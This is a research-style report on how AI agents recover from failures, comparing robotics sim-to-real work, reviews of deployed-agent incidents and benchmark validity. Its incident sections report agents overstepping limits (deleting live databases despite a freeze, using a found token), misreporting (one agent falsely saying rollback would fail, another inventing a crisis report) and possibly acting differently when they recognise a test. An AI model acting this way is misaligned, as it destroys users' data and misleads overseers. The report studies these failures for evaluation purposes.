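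The system trains two policies for each task, one to do the task and one to repair the scene. On the real robots, a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, checks images from four cameras every ten seconds and specifies a repair if something has gone wrong. The recovery policy attempts it, and Gemini compares the scene with the original images before the task starts again. If the repair fails or the policy hasn't learned it, a person takes over and demonstrates what to do. The system adds successful runs and human demonstrations to its training data, a method called DAgger.

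The table shows the share of 20 real trials that succeeded in each case.

| Task | Base policy | After real-world fine-tuning | With recovery skills too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil box | 20% | 70% | 85% |
| Stack rings | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Draw tile | 25% | 85% | 90% |
| Discard tile | 15% | 80% | 85% |
| Average | 23.8% | 77.5% | 87.5% |

The base policy started from π0.5, a general robot-control model already trained on large collections of robot data. Liu, Cheng and colleagues describe using successful runs in the digital twin as the initial training data for each task. The 23.8% therefore probably reflects both π0.5's earlier training and the simulated runs, although they do not list the base policy's data separately. They also do not report how well π0.5 did without the twin, so it is unclear how much of the 23.8% is due to simulation.

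Most of the improvement came from real-world fine-tuning, which added 53.7 percentage points, or 43 of the 80 trials. Recovery skills added another 10 points, or eight trials. If we treat the two sets of trials as independent, the standard error of that 10-point gain is about 6 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from near zero to about 20 points.

Those 10 points don't come purely from simulation either. The recovery policy learned first from runs in the twin, then from human demonstrations and its own successful repairs on real robots. Simulation clearly gave the researchers a safe place to discover repairs, but they did not test a version trained without the twin, so how much simulation contributed to the final skill is unknown. Such a version might have needed many more demonstrations, or it might have done just as well.

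As the robots learned to draw a tile, the one task where the researchers tracked human help, they quickly needed less of it. People took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth.

### How enterprise software differs

Physical laws are the same at every site, but business rules differ between companies. Lu and colleagues in Hong Kong and Xu, Li and colleagues in Michigan used the same model of robot under the same gravity. One company's software, however, may remove a user's equipment when their clearance drops, while another's may only notify a manager. Such differences help explain why the models that Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues trained on simulated companies did much worse on companies with unfamiliar rules.

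Many physical properties also vary smoothly within known limits. A robot that can stand up with a 12-kilogram torso will probably manage with 13 kilograms. Some software properties vary in the same way, such as delay length or the number of requests allowed per minute, and developers could randomise these in a simulated app. But there is no halfway point between a rule that removes equipment and one that sends a notification. Widening the ranges of existing properties could therefore produce a heavier plate, but not the ladder or a hidden rule.

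A four-legged robot described by He and Xu infers the conditions around it from its recent movements and adapts within a fraction of a second. A software agent could similarly learn from a few refused requests how long a service requires it to wait. Learning business rules this way is riskier, because experiments like those run by Mishra and colleagues' agents would change real records in live software.

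Robots can usually sense that they have fallen because their sensors measure the direction of gravity, but a fall can disrupt other measurements. ANYmal's usual height estimate became unreliable when it lay on the ground, and the robot sometimes tried to walk before it had stood up. Lee and colleagues solved this by training a separate network to estimate height from the robot's joint positions and orientation. Software agents have a similar problem when they check their work against an out-of-date copy of the data, but they often have no equivalent of the gravity sensor. If a workflow reverses a change after the agent's last call, the agent gets no signal to check again.

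The table compares common software faults with a fall. The ratings are a judgement based on these differences, not the result of an experiment.

| Software fault | Signal to the agent | What a simulator can vary | Resemblance to a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Clear error | Quota and waiting time | Close |
| Timeout while reading a record | Clear error | Length and frequency of delays | Close |
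| Timeout while issuing a refund | Clear error, but unknown outcome | Delay, and whether the refund went through | Partial |
| Missing tool or expired login | Usually a clear error | Which routes remain open | Partial |
| Stale or incomplete data | Usually none | Age of the data and what is missing | Weak |
| Company workflow that undoes a change | None | Only rules that developers think to include | Weak |

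Among software failures, rate limits are the most like a robot's fall, because the agent usually only needs to wait. A timeout is similar only if repeating the call is harmless, as a robot's second attempt to stand up normally is. The success of fall recovery is therefore a reason for optimism that waiting and retrying will carry over to production software, but it is little evidence about whether finding a duplicate payment or tracing the effects of a hidden rule will.

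A robot simulator can only approximate physics, but a developer copy of an app can run the vendor's actual code with the company's own rules. Such a copy could be far more accurate than Recova's digital twin, although it would still lack live traffic and some outside services. Vats and colleagues tested a real arm by giving it the wrong position for a shelf. A developer could run a similar test in the copy by dropping an acknowledgement and counting how many refunds the agent issues.

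## What do reports from deployed agents say about recovery?

In most public reports of deployed agents trying to recover, the recovery failed or was only partial, and often a person had to notice the problem and repair the damage. Unlike benchmark results, these reports come from real work. But people rarely write about recoveries that go smoothly, so the reports can show how recovery fails in production but not how often it fails.

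### A review of 50 agent systems

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, reviewed public evidence about recovery in 50 systems, up to 9 November 2026:

- 12 platforms that keep agents running for long periods, such as OpenHands and n8n, which an earlier study had selected
- 26 harnesses for coding agents, found through GitHub, software registries and curated lists
- 12 research systems that propose a recovery or reliability method, such as Atomix

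Hapuarachchi checked each system for eight recovery mechanisms, and counted a report as real use only if an identifiable user described using the mechanism in a real run. All 128 such reports concern the 38 platforms and harnesses.

| Mechanism | What it does | Reports from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and resume | Saves progress so that an interrupted run can continue | 27 |
| Trace logs | Record what the agent did, so that someone can find the problem | 25 |
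| Human approval or interruption | Lets a person block an action or stop a run | 22 |
| Retry and timeout | Repeats a failed call or abandons a slow one | 20 |
| Rollback or undo | Reverses the agent's own changes, such as file edits | 15 |
| Sandbox | Confines the agent to an isolated space | 12 |
| Validation checks | Test a result before the agent continues | 7 |
| Compensation | Offsets effects in outside systems | 0 |

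Of the 128 reports, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. The other 10 are unclear.

In 27 reports, checkpoints fully recovered one run, partially recovered 13 and failed to recover 13. Typically, the user had to delete a leftover lock file by hand before the session would resume, or the session resumed without its settings. Rollback fully recovered one of 15 runs. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

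Of the incidents involving human approval, seven ended in full recovery and nine in failure. Some users stopped an agent that was stuck in a loop. But a user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" to get past a stalled installation, and the agent then ran a command that deleted files in the user's home folders. Of the incidents involving trace logs, seven ended in full recovery and none in failure. Logs can't fix problems themselves, so in those cases a person read the log and made the repair.

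None of the 38 platforms and harnesses offered a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, clean up only their own records after a failed step. Researchers have tested compensation on benchmarks in three research systems, but for 11 of the 12 research systems, Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone operating them. An agent in production that has charged a customer twice therefore has to work out the repair itself, using its ordinary tools.

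### Why the review does not give failure rates

Of the 128 reports, 98 rest only on GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks, so the reports don't show that checkpoints fail 96% of the time. If 1% of 100,000 resumed sessions went wrong, users would have 1,000 problems to report and no reason to file issues about the other 99,000 sessions.

The count also isn't weighted by how much people use each system. Each of the 128 reports is one outcome for one pairing of a system with a mechanism, so a harness that has resumed a million sessions counts the same as one that has resumed fifty.

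Classifying the outcomes sometimes required judgement. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, classified the evidence separately. In 35 cases they agreed that someone had used a mechanism but disagreed about how the run turned out. Hapuarachchi later checked every label, but no second person did.

The review is also more informative about harnesses than about models. For example, a leftover lock file blocks a resumed session whichever model is running, and recovery training would not change that. The review is indirectly relevant to transfer, because an agent that has practised in a simulated app where undo always works may rely on it in production, where undo can miss some changes or erase a colleague's work.

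### Eight weeks of silent failures

GitHub issues mostly cover failures that a user has noticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines what happens before anyone notices, using a personal-assistant system that Wu operates. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its user through WhatsApp and Discord. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while its automated checks showed nothing wrong.

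A person noticed about 70% of the silent failures, usually because a message looked odd or never arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none, partly because Wu's selection criteria excluded any failure that a test caught early. The 70% may also be unusually high because Wu set aside half an hour a week to read the system's output as a user would.

The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as a notepad but the system used as a control file. Any text in the file triggered an instruction for the model to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed that code from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies. Each component worked as designed, and the agent had no sign that its note had caused a problem.

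The 60-day failure was in a backup to an external drive. The Mac's security settings blocked scheduled jobs from reaching the drive, and Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding this one. The same settings also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal. An agent could easily be misled in the same way, because an empty result can mean either that nothing is there or that the tool was denied access.

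In four incidents, the system turned an error into a believable message. In one, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error text ended up in the notes for a nightly summary. The model then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it to the user as routine news.

Wu estimates that noticing a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. Some repairs made matters worse. A new function for retrying failed steps silently stopped about twenty scripts partway through. Another problem went through five fixes before someone found the right one, which was to copy a single file. Wu, who develops the system with Claude, warns that an AI collaborator tends to jump from a symptom to a plausible fix unless strict rules require it to find the cause first.

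Wu also audited how much the system's checks had helped in the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks missed a kind of problem that nobody had thought of. The checks added after each incident would at least partly block a recurrence of 13 of the 15 (87%).

Simulated apps probably have the same limitation. Turning each production incident into an injected fault prepares agents for known failures, but a new failure may be of a kind the simulator doesn't include.

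The study covers one system with one operator, and Claude helped write both the incident reports and the paper. The study also leaves out any failure that was still hidden when it ended, so some failures may have lasted longer than 60 days.

### Three deleted databases

The best-known incidents are loud by comparison, because an agent deleted a company's live data.

In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building apps with AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. When he asked why, the agent answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware.

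The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but this was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. An article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery instead. The two accounts may both be true, since a statement quoted by The Stack shows Replit's chief executive telling users that the platform kept backups and could restore a project with one click. Under either account, a user who trusted the agent's advice might have given up on data that still existed.

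The second deletion seems to have begun as an attempted repair. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account from the hosting company Railway, that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database.

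PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, made the loss public, and Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Railway had offsite backups throughout, but the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard. An agent that checked the dashboard could reasonably have concluded that nothing was left to restore.

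Recovery also depended on the type of deletion. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same recovery. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. Railway (2026) has since made volume deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its dashboard.

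Abdelwahab argues that agents lack a "recovery instinct" and tend to keep going after a mistake, when a person would stop and ask for help. This fits some of Wu's incidents, but Abdelwahab gives no data. Railway also had an interest in drawing attention to the agent, because its own software had allowed an instant, permanent deletion. Agents do sometimes ask for help, as the strongest models did in Limbo when they couldn't read the records.

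The third case shows that noticing a mistake is not enough to recover from it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent reported this itself, in the message quoted in the headline: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." It was more honest than Replit's agent, but the outcome was worse because backups restored only part of the data.

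### How limited autonomy hides recovery failures

Most deployed agents have had few chances to cause this kind of damage. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. Developers of 60 of these reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened. The number was at most ten for 68% of the 60 agents and under five for 47%.

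Agents encounter fewer failures in short runs. If 2% of tool calls fail, a run of ten calls has an 18% chance of including a failure, and a run of 100 calls has an 87% chance. When a short run goes wrong, a reviewer can correct the result, and the company may record a completed task rather than a failed recovery.

Many agents also can't do much harm. One team's agent investigates faults in live software and writes reports for engineers, but it has no permission to change anything, so mishandling a timeout can't lead it to issue a second refund. A good record in such a job is weak evidence that the agent could recover safely if it had more permissions.

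When an agent makes a lasting mistake, its developers may not find out quickly. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps doctors get insurance approval for treatment, whose errors become apparent only through financial losses or delays for patients.

The interviews also suggest that few companies were training agents to recover. Fourteen of the 20 teams used existing models without further training, and only one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. The developers of those models may have trained them on simulated failures, but interviews with their customers can't show whether that helped.

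Agents have probably become more independent since then. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) cites Anthropic data on how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before returning control to the user. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late 2025 to over 45 minutes in early 2026. Only about one turn in a thousand lasts that long, so typical use may have changed less.

Newer surveys provide little information about recovery because they measure how widely companies use agents, not what happens when a tool fails. In the surveys that *DEMM-Bench* lists, the share of organisations with agents in production ranges from 2% to 57%, depending on what counts as production.

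### Testing models on recorded failures

Records of real sessions can show what a model does at the moment of failure, before anyone steps in. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 252,557 sessions from two deployed harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Most of the agents ran on ByteDance's Doubao models.

The researchers find points where the deployed agent behaved badly and cut the record just before each one. For a failure, the record includes the error but not the agent's response to it. They give the record to another model and ask for its next turn. Three language models score the answer from 0 to 5, and an average of at least 4 is a pass. The researchers don't replay the session, so the method also works for sessions that used a company's private tools.

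Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, passed an average of 28.9% of the tests of how they respond to failures. The table shows a selection.

| What the model should do | Recorded cases | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use an error message or log that it already has | 197 | 52.7% |
| Deal with a failed earlier step before continuing | 96 | 47.1% |
| Change its approach after repeated failures | 48 | 25.0% |
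| Reread a file after an editing conflict | 143 | 14.2% |
| Retry, or find another way to deliver, a message that failed to send | 142 | 2.4% |
| Ask for the log of a failed background job before doing anything else | 98 | 0.6% |

The first and last rows differ mainly in whether the model already has the information. When models were given an error message, they used it about half the time, but they almost never asked for a log they hadn't seen. Benchmarks with injected faults usually return the error in the tool's reply, so they don't test whether an agent will look for the cause.

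These pass rates are low partly because of how the tests are designed. Every case comes from a point where a deployed agent had already made the mistake, so the tests leave out failures that agents handled well. The scoring is also strict, so a model that checked a job's status first and asked for the log one turn later could fail, even though it might have recovered. Across all of TraceDance's tests, only 38.1% of failed answers repeated the original bad behaviour, while 57.0% avoided it but fell short in some other way.

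The grading is reasonably reliable but not exact. Two human reviewers both confirmed the original bad behaviour in 84 of 100 sampled cases, and in those 84 cases the automated pass-or-fail decisions matched the human decisions 81% of the time.

Developers could use the method to help test transfer by giving a model the same recorded failures before and after it trains in a simulated app. Min and colleagues did not make that comparison. The comparison would cover only the model's choice of response, because the method never carries out the model's next action. It couldn't show, for example, whether a retried message would arrive, or arrive twice.

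## What does a benchmark recovery score predict?

No published study appears to have tested whether agents that recover well in a benchmark also recover well in production software. The predictive validity of recovery scores, meaning how well they forecast performance in real use, is therefore unknown. Robotics researchers have repeatedly measured predictive validity by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots. Their work offers a method for testing software agents and shows how a simulator can lead to a bad choice even when its results correlate highly with real ones.

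### Correlation and ranking errors

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²)

Sᵢ and Rᵢ are policy i's success rates in simulation and in reality, and S̄ and R̄ are their averages over all policies.

A developer choosing between policies mainly needs the simulated scores to rank them correctly. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Each policy is compared with the others that the simulated scores rank in the wrong order relative to it. Its rank violation is the largest difference in real-world success between it and any of those policies, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these violations over all policies, and lower is better. The table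 applies both measures to three invented policies.

| | Real robot | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 70% | 95% |
| Policy B | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| Policy C | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0.13 | 0 |

The first simulator has the higher correlation, but it ranks B above A, so a developer who relies on it will choose B, whose real success rate is 20 points lower. This error gives the simulator an MMRV of (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) / 3, or 0.13. The second simulator has a lower correlation because it exaggerates A's lead, but its ranking is correct.

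Two older measures use only rank order. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For the first simulator, Spearman's correlation is 0.5 and Kendall's τ is 0.33. Both values would be the same if A and B differed by only one point in reality, even though putting them in the wrong order would then hardly matter.

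### Robot policies in simulation and reality

Li, Hsu and colleagues devised the MMRV to test SIMPLER, their set of simulated tasks for robot arms. With six saved versions of robot models on three kinds of task, the correlation averaged 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056. They tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements, and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, without building exact copies of the real rooms. When they randomised the scene's appearance instead of matching it, the correlation fell to 0.778 and the MMRV rose to 0.143.

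Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, built simulated scenes from short videos of real ones. Across six pairs of scenes, the correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was at least 0.81. PolaRiS scores also correlated at 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots. For these results, they first had to train each policy briefly on simulated images from other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies, and too much training lowered it again. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, also found a strong correlation for soft objects such as rope, both across policies and as each policy improved during training.

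A benchmark can't rank policies that all score about the same. In the PolaRiS study, nearly every policy scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, but the same policies ranged from poor to good on real robots. Some recovery benchmarks have the same problem. Every model scored 100% on ClawEnvKit's recovery measure, and the two newest models in AgentFaultBench succeeded in every recoverable run with a known outcome.

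How well a simulator predicts real-world performance can also depend on the models and tasks tested. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with real robots, using five newer models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. SIMPLER's results had an average Pearson correlation of only 0.402 with the real-robot results, although the tasks also differed from those in the original study. REALM, the best of the three, averaged 0.785.

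On real robots, unfamiliar objects harmed the policies' performance most, followed by changes to the layout, the wording of instructions and the scene's appearance. Of the three simulators, only REALM produced the same order, and it also ranked the policies most accurately. Three simulators are too few to establish a rule, but the same comparison makes sense for recovery. If lost acknowledgements do more damage than rate limits in production, they should also do more damage in the benchmark.

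Light training in REALM further improved its predictions, raising the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and halving the MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. The researchers warn that too much training makes the predictions worse, because the policies then memorise fixed movements. They ran each real test only five times per policy, task and kind of change, so the real rankings are quite noisy.

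Simulated scores can be too low and still rank policies correctly. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a robot's workspace in simulation from a short video and tested three policies on two tasks. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success, except for one policy that did equally poorly in both. Simulated and real success had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on the two tasks, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of ranking errors, was zero on both. A steady gap distorts estimates of how often a robot will fail, but not comparisons between policies. The evidence is thin because chance alone would put three policies in the right order one time in six, and with only 15 trials per policy, a single trial changes the success rate by 6.7 points.

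A simulated score may not even predict results on a slightly different simulated test. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models in simulation and changed one condition at a time: the starting positions, the wording of the instructions, or the number of actions a model takes before it looks again. The effects were large for some models and small for others, and sometimes reversed which of two models scored higher.

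Two models each succeeded about 98% of the time from a benchmark's standard starting positions. With the target object moved a few centimetres, one model succeeded 89.5% of the time and the other 22.1%. Further training could also make a model worse without lowering its standard score. On one task, that score stayed at 100% while success with the object moved fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. A recovery benchmark in which only the first call ever fails could miss similar differences between agents.

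Noise in the real trials limits every such comparison. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), real trials of two policies showed with confidence which was better on only two of five tasks. The simulated ranking matched the real one on the first of these tasks and disagreed on the other. The paper does not report an MMRV, because a ranking error means little when the real ranking is uncertain.

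### How much a correlation guarantees

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated the worst-case loss in success, rather than the likely loss, for a developer who relies on a simulator with a given correlation. None of the 51 correlations published in eleven robotics papers guaranteed that picking the top-scoring policy for each task would keep the loss below five points. Even at a correlation of 0.995, the loss could reach 14.4 points.

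The MMRV gives a more useful limit. With K policies and a single top-scoring policy on each task, the average loss per task is at most

K × MMRV / 2

For the first simulator in the example above, this is 3 × 0.133 / 2, or 20 points, the same amount the developer loses by choosing B.

In four of the eleven comparisons with full results available, choosing a policy for each task by its simulated score worked worse than using the best overall policy for every task. In one of these, choosing by SIMPLER's scores led to an average loss of 41.5 points per task, compared with 25.5 for the best overall policy.

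A correlation between benchmark and production scores can mislead if it comes mostly from differences between tasks, and recovery scores seem especially prone to this. Agents probably recover from most temporary rate limits but few hidden side effects, both in benchmarks and in production. If a study pooled all faults, the correlation could be high even if benchmark scores didn't distinguish good agents from bad ones. It would be better to compare agents separately on each type of fault.

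But a company choosing one agent for everything needs each agent's average score as well as the rankings within each type. Suppose agent A is slightly better than B on four types of fault and much worse on the fifth. A benchmark could rank them correctly on all five but understate the large difference, so that A comes out ahead overall. In one set of published robot results, Viola found that a simulator with a perfect MMRV could still lead a developer to deploy a policy 52 points worse than the best one.

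### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Simulation can also help a developer estimate how often a single policy succeeds in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method SureSim. They run a small number of test cases both in simulation and on a real robot, and many more in simulation only. The simplest version of the estimate is:

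estimate = average result in the simulation-only cases + average of (real − simulated) in the paired cases

Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 700 simulation-only cases. In 50 paired cases, it succeeds in 62% of the simulated trials and 70% of the real ones. The estimated real success rate is 60 + (70 − 62), or 68%. The correction removes the simulator's average error, so the simulator doesn't have to be accurate.

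However, it does have to predict which cases are harder than others. The uncertainty in the correction depends on how much the difference between real and simulated results varies from case to case:

variance(real − simulated) = variance(real) + variance(simulated) − 2 × covariance

If real and simulated results have the same variance, the left side is smaller than the variance of the real results only when their correlation is above 0.5. Below 0.5, subtracting the simulated results adds noise, and the developer would do better to use the real trials alone.

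The experiments fit this pattern. SureSim saved about 25% of the real trials the developer would otherwise have needed when the correlation was 0.72, about 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was about −0.05. In the last case, the robot did well from all the starting positions, and the simulator did not capture the small differences that remained.

These correlations are across test cases for one policy, whereas those for SIMPLER and PolaRiS are across policies. A recovery benchmark could rank agents correctly without predicting which refunds an agent will mishandle. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other machines, points out that researchers rarely measure whether an individual pass in simulation carries over to reality.

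### The nearest evidence for software agents

Recovery results for software agents, such as UndoBench's conditional recovery rate of 47%, have no equivalent figure from production. The closest evidence concerns ordinary task success. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked teams on public tests and then on hidden ones. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for carrying out the tasks (13 teams). Average planning scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tests.

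The second result is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. The hidden tests were also a benchmark, not production software. But performance should carry over more easily from public tests to hidden tests of the same kind than to live software, so even the planning result is a reason for caution.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses 574 benchmark runs of a deployed data-analysis agent. Only 300 questions were needed to reproduce the full benchmark's ranking almost exactly (Spearman 0.992). Using fewer questions makes the benchmark cheaper to run, but the close match doesn't show whether a high score means better results for users.

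The harness also limits what a score can predict. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a set of tasks drawn from companies' real requirements, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in the Claude Code harness and 53.45 in Codex. A company that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another may therefore see different performance from what it measured.

Some benchmarks may even reward behaviour that would be less safe in production. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated health records. When an agent sends a change, the harness reports success but leaves the record unchanged, and the grader scores only the message the agent sent. An agent that reads the record back will find its change missing and may send it again, while an agent that doesn't check moves on and passes.

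### Reweighting a score by fault type

Without a direct comparison, a company can at least adjust a benchmark score for the faults that its own software produces:

production recovery = Σ (share of fault f in production × recovery rate on f)

This assumes that the agent recovers from each type of fault as often in production as in the benchmark. The table gives recovery rates for an invented agent and the mix of faults at two invented companies.

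| Fault | Benchmark recovery | Share at first company | Share at second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Timeout while reading a record | 85% | 30% | 20% |
| Incomplete data | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| A fault missing from the benchmark | Unknown | 0% | 30% |
| Predicted production recovery | | 78.5% | 52% to 82% |

For the first company, the prediction is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.2 × 40, or 78.5%. The same agent would score 71.7% on a benchmark with equal numbers of the three faults. For the second company, the prediction is 52% if the agent never recovers from the missing fault and 82% if it always does.

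Running the benchmark more often would not narrow that range. If each rate came from 50 runs, chance would add only about 6 points of error either way to the first company's 78.5%. The second company would learn far more by adding the missing fault to the benchmark, even with just a few runs.

AgentFaultBench shows how much the mix of faults can matter. Gupta gave each test condition the same weight and cautions that these weights do not estimate how often the faults occur. A detailed recovery message lowered GPT-4o mini's success by about 8 points overall, but the loss was 25 points on runs with rate limits and zero on all other runs. In a separate experiment, the detailed message lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success by a similar amount overall, but all of the loss came from bursts of server errors. A company with many rate limits and few server errors would want to avoid the message with GPT-4o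 mini, but might see no harm from it with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Small differences in recovery add up over long tasks. Suppose a task needs 50 calls, each call has a 2% chance of a fault, the faults are independent, and the task fails only if the agent doesn't recover from one of them. Then:

task success = (1 − 0.02 × (1 − recovery))⁵⁰

With 78.5% recovery, the agent completes about 81% of tasks. With 52%, it completes about 62%, and with no recovery at all about 36%.

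Finding the shares is the hardest part. Public incidents are a poor guide, since the 128 field reports in Hapuarachchi's review mostly reflect what users complained about. A company's own logs are better, but they record errors and miss most silent failures. To estimate how common silent failures are, a company could randomly sample calls that seemed to succeed and compare the responses with its records.

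### What the weighted sum leaves out

Faults in production are often not independent. A service outage can make every call in one task fail while thousands of other tasks run normally. Suppose 2% of calls still fail, but all of them are in the 2% of tasks that run during an outage. The other 98% of tasks have no faults, so average task success is higher than the formula predicts. But the failures are harder to recover from, because retrying doesn't help and the substitute tool may be down too, and they affect many customers at once.

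Agents can also change the mix of failures. When many agents share a quota, one that retries too quickly causes more rate-limit errors for the others. The mix a company measured with its old agent may therefore be wrong for a new one.

The sum also gives every failure the same weight, however much harm it does. Out of 1,000 faults at the first company, the agent would fail to recover from 50 rate limits, 45 timeouts and 120 cases of incomplete data. If each rate limit or timeout failure costs $2 in delay and each incomplete data failure costs $40 in wrong payments, incomplete data accounts for $4,800 of the $4,990 total. Raising recovery to 100% for rate limits or to 65% for incomplete data would add the same 5 points to the score, but the first would save $100 and the second $2,000.

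Finally, faults with the same name can need different responses. A rate limit may clear in a fifth of a second or in an hour. A timed-out refund may or may not have gone through. A company can split such a category when it knows the difference matters, but it then needs a separate recovery rate and share of faults for each new category.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might also behave differently if it realizes it is in a test. Simulated apps contain many clues, such as invented customers, empty histories and errors that always occur on the first call. Neither a recovery rate nor the weighted sum would reveal this.

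In ToolMaze, some models' completion rates on tasks with silent faults rose sharply when the models were warned that tools might fail. This is indirect evidence that recognising a test could have a large effect on an agent's behaviour. An agent that recognises a fault-injection test has effectively received the same warning, so it may check results that it would accept without question in production. But an agent that believes no real money is at stake may instead take less care over a refund.

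If recognising tests raised every agent's score equally, the ranking would stay the same, as it did with the steady gap in DREAM. The ranking could change if some agents recognise tests more often than others. Suppose one agent recovers from 90% of faults in tests and 70% in production, while another recovers from 80% and 78%. The benchmark would rank the first agent higher, even though the second recovers from more faults in production.

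Developers could test for this by running the same agent on the same fault twice, once in an obvious test and once with realistic names, histories and error messages. They should change one clue at a time, because models can react to details that have nothing to do with testing. In experiments by Ide and colleagues, adding two irrelevant words to the instructions lowered one robot model's success by 76 points.

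### A study that would measure predictive validity

To test whether recovery scores predict production results, researchers would need to run the same agents, in the same harness, on the same kinds of faults both in a sandbox and on live software. Starting with unrestricted live runs would be dangerous, so the study could use three settings.

| Setting | What the agent can change | What it measures | What it misses |
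|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Only simulated or copied records | Full recovery from injected faults | Live traffic and unknown faults |
| Shadow run | Nothing, because the harness withholds its changes | Whether the agent notices and diagnoses live faults, and what it tries first | The effects of its response |
| Limited live run | A few low-value records, with a spending cap | Full recovery, including duplicates and later side effects | Rare and expensive failures |

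In a shadow run, the agent receives copies of real requests and reads live data while a person or an older system does the work. This exposes the agent to realistic faults at little risk. But once the agent tries to change something, the live records no longer match what it expects, so researchers should score only its behaviour up to that point.

Only the limited live run shows whether a recovery worked. A company could start with refunds under $50 on accounts it owns, and deliberately drop some confirmations after the refund has gone through. It could then count the refunds each account received. Researchers also need to reproduce the same faults in the sandbox. This is easier with a tool such as the one in *AgentCheck* (2026), which lets developers replay a fault on their own agent, apply a fix and test again.

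Before the live runs begin, the researchers should write down the recovery rate they predict for each agent and fault. Otherwise they could adjust the weights afterwards until the prediction fits. They should also assign live requests to agents at random, so that no agent gets the easy ones.

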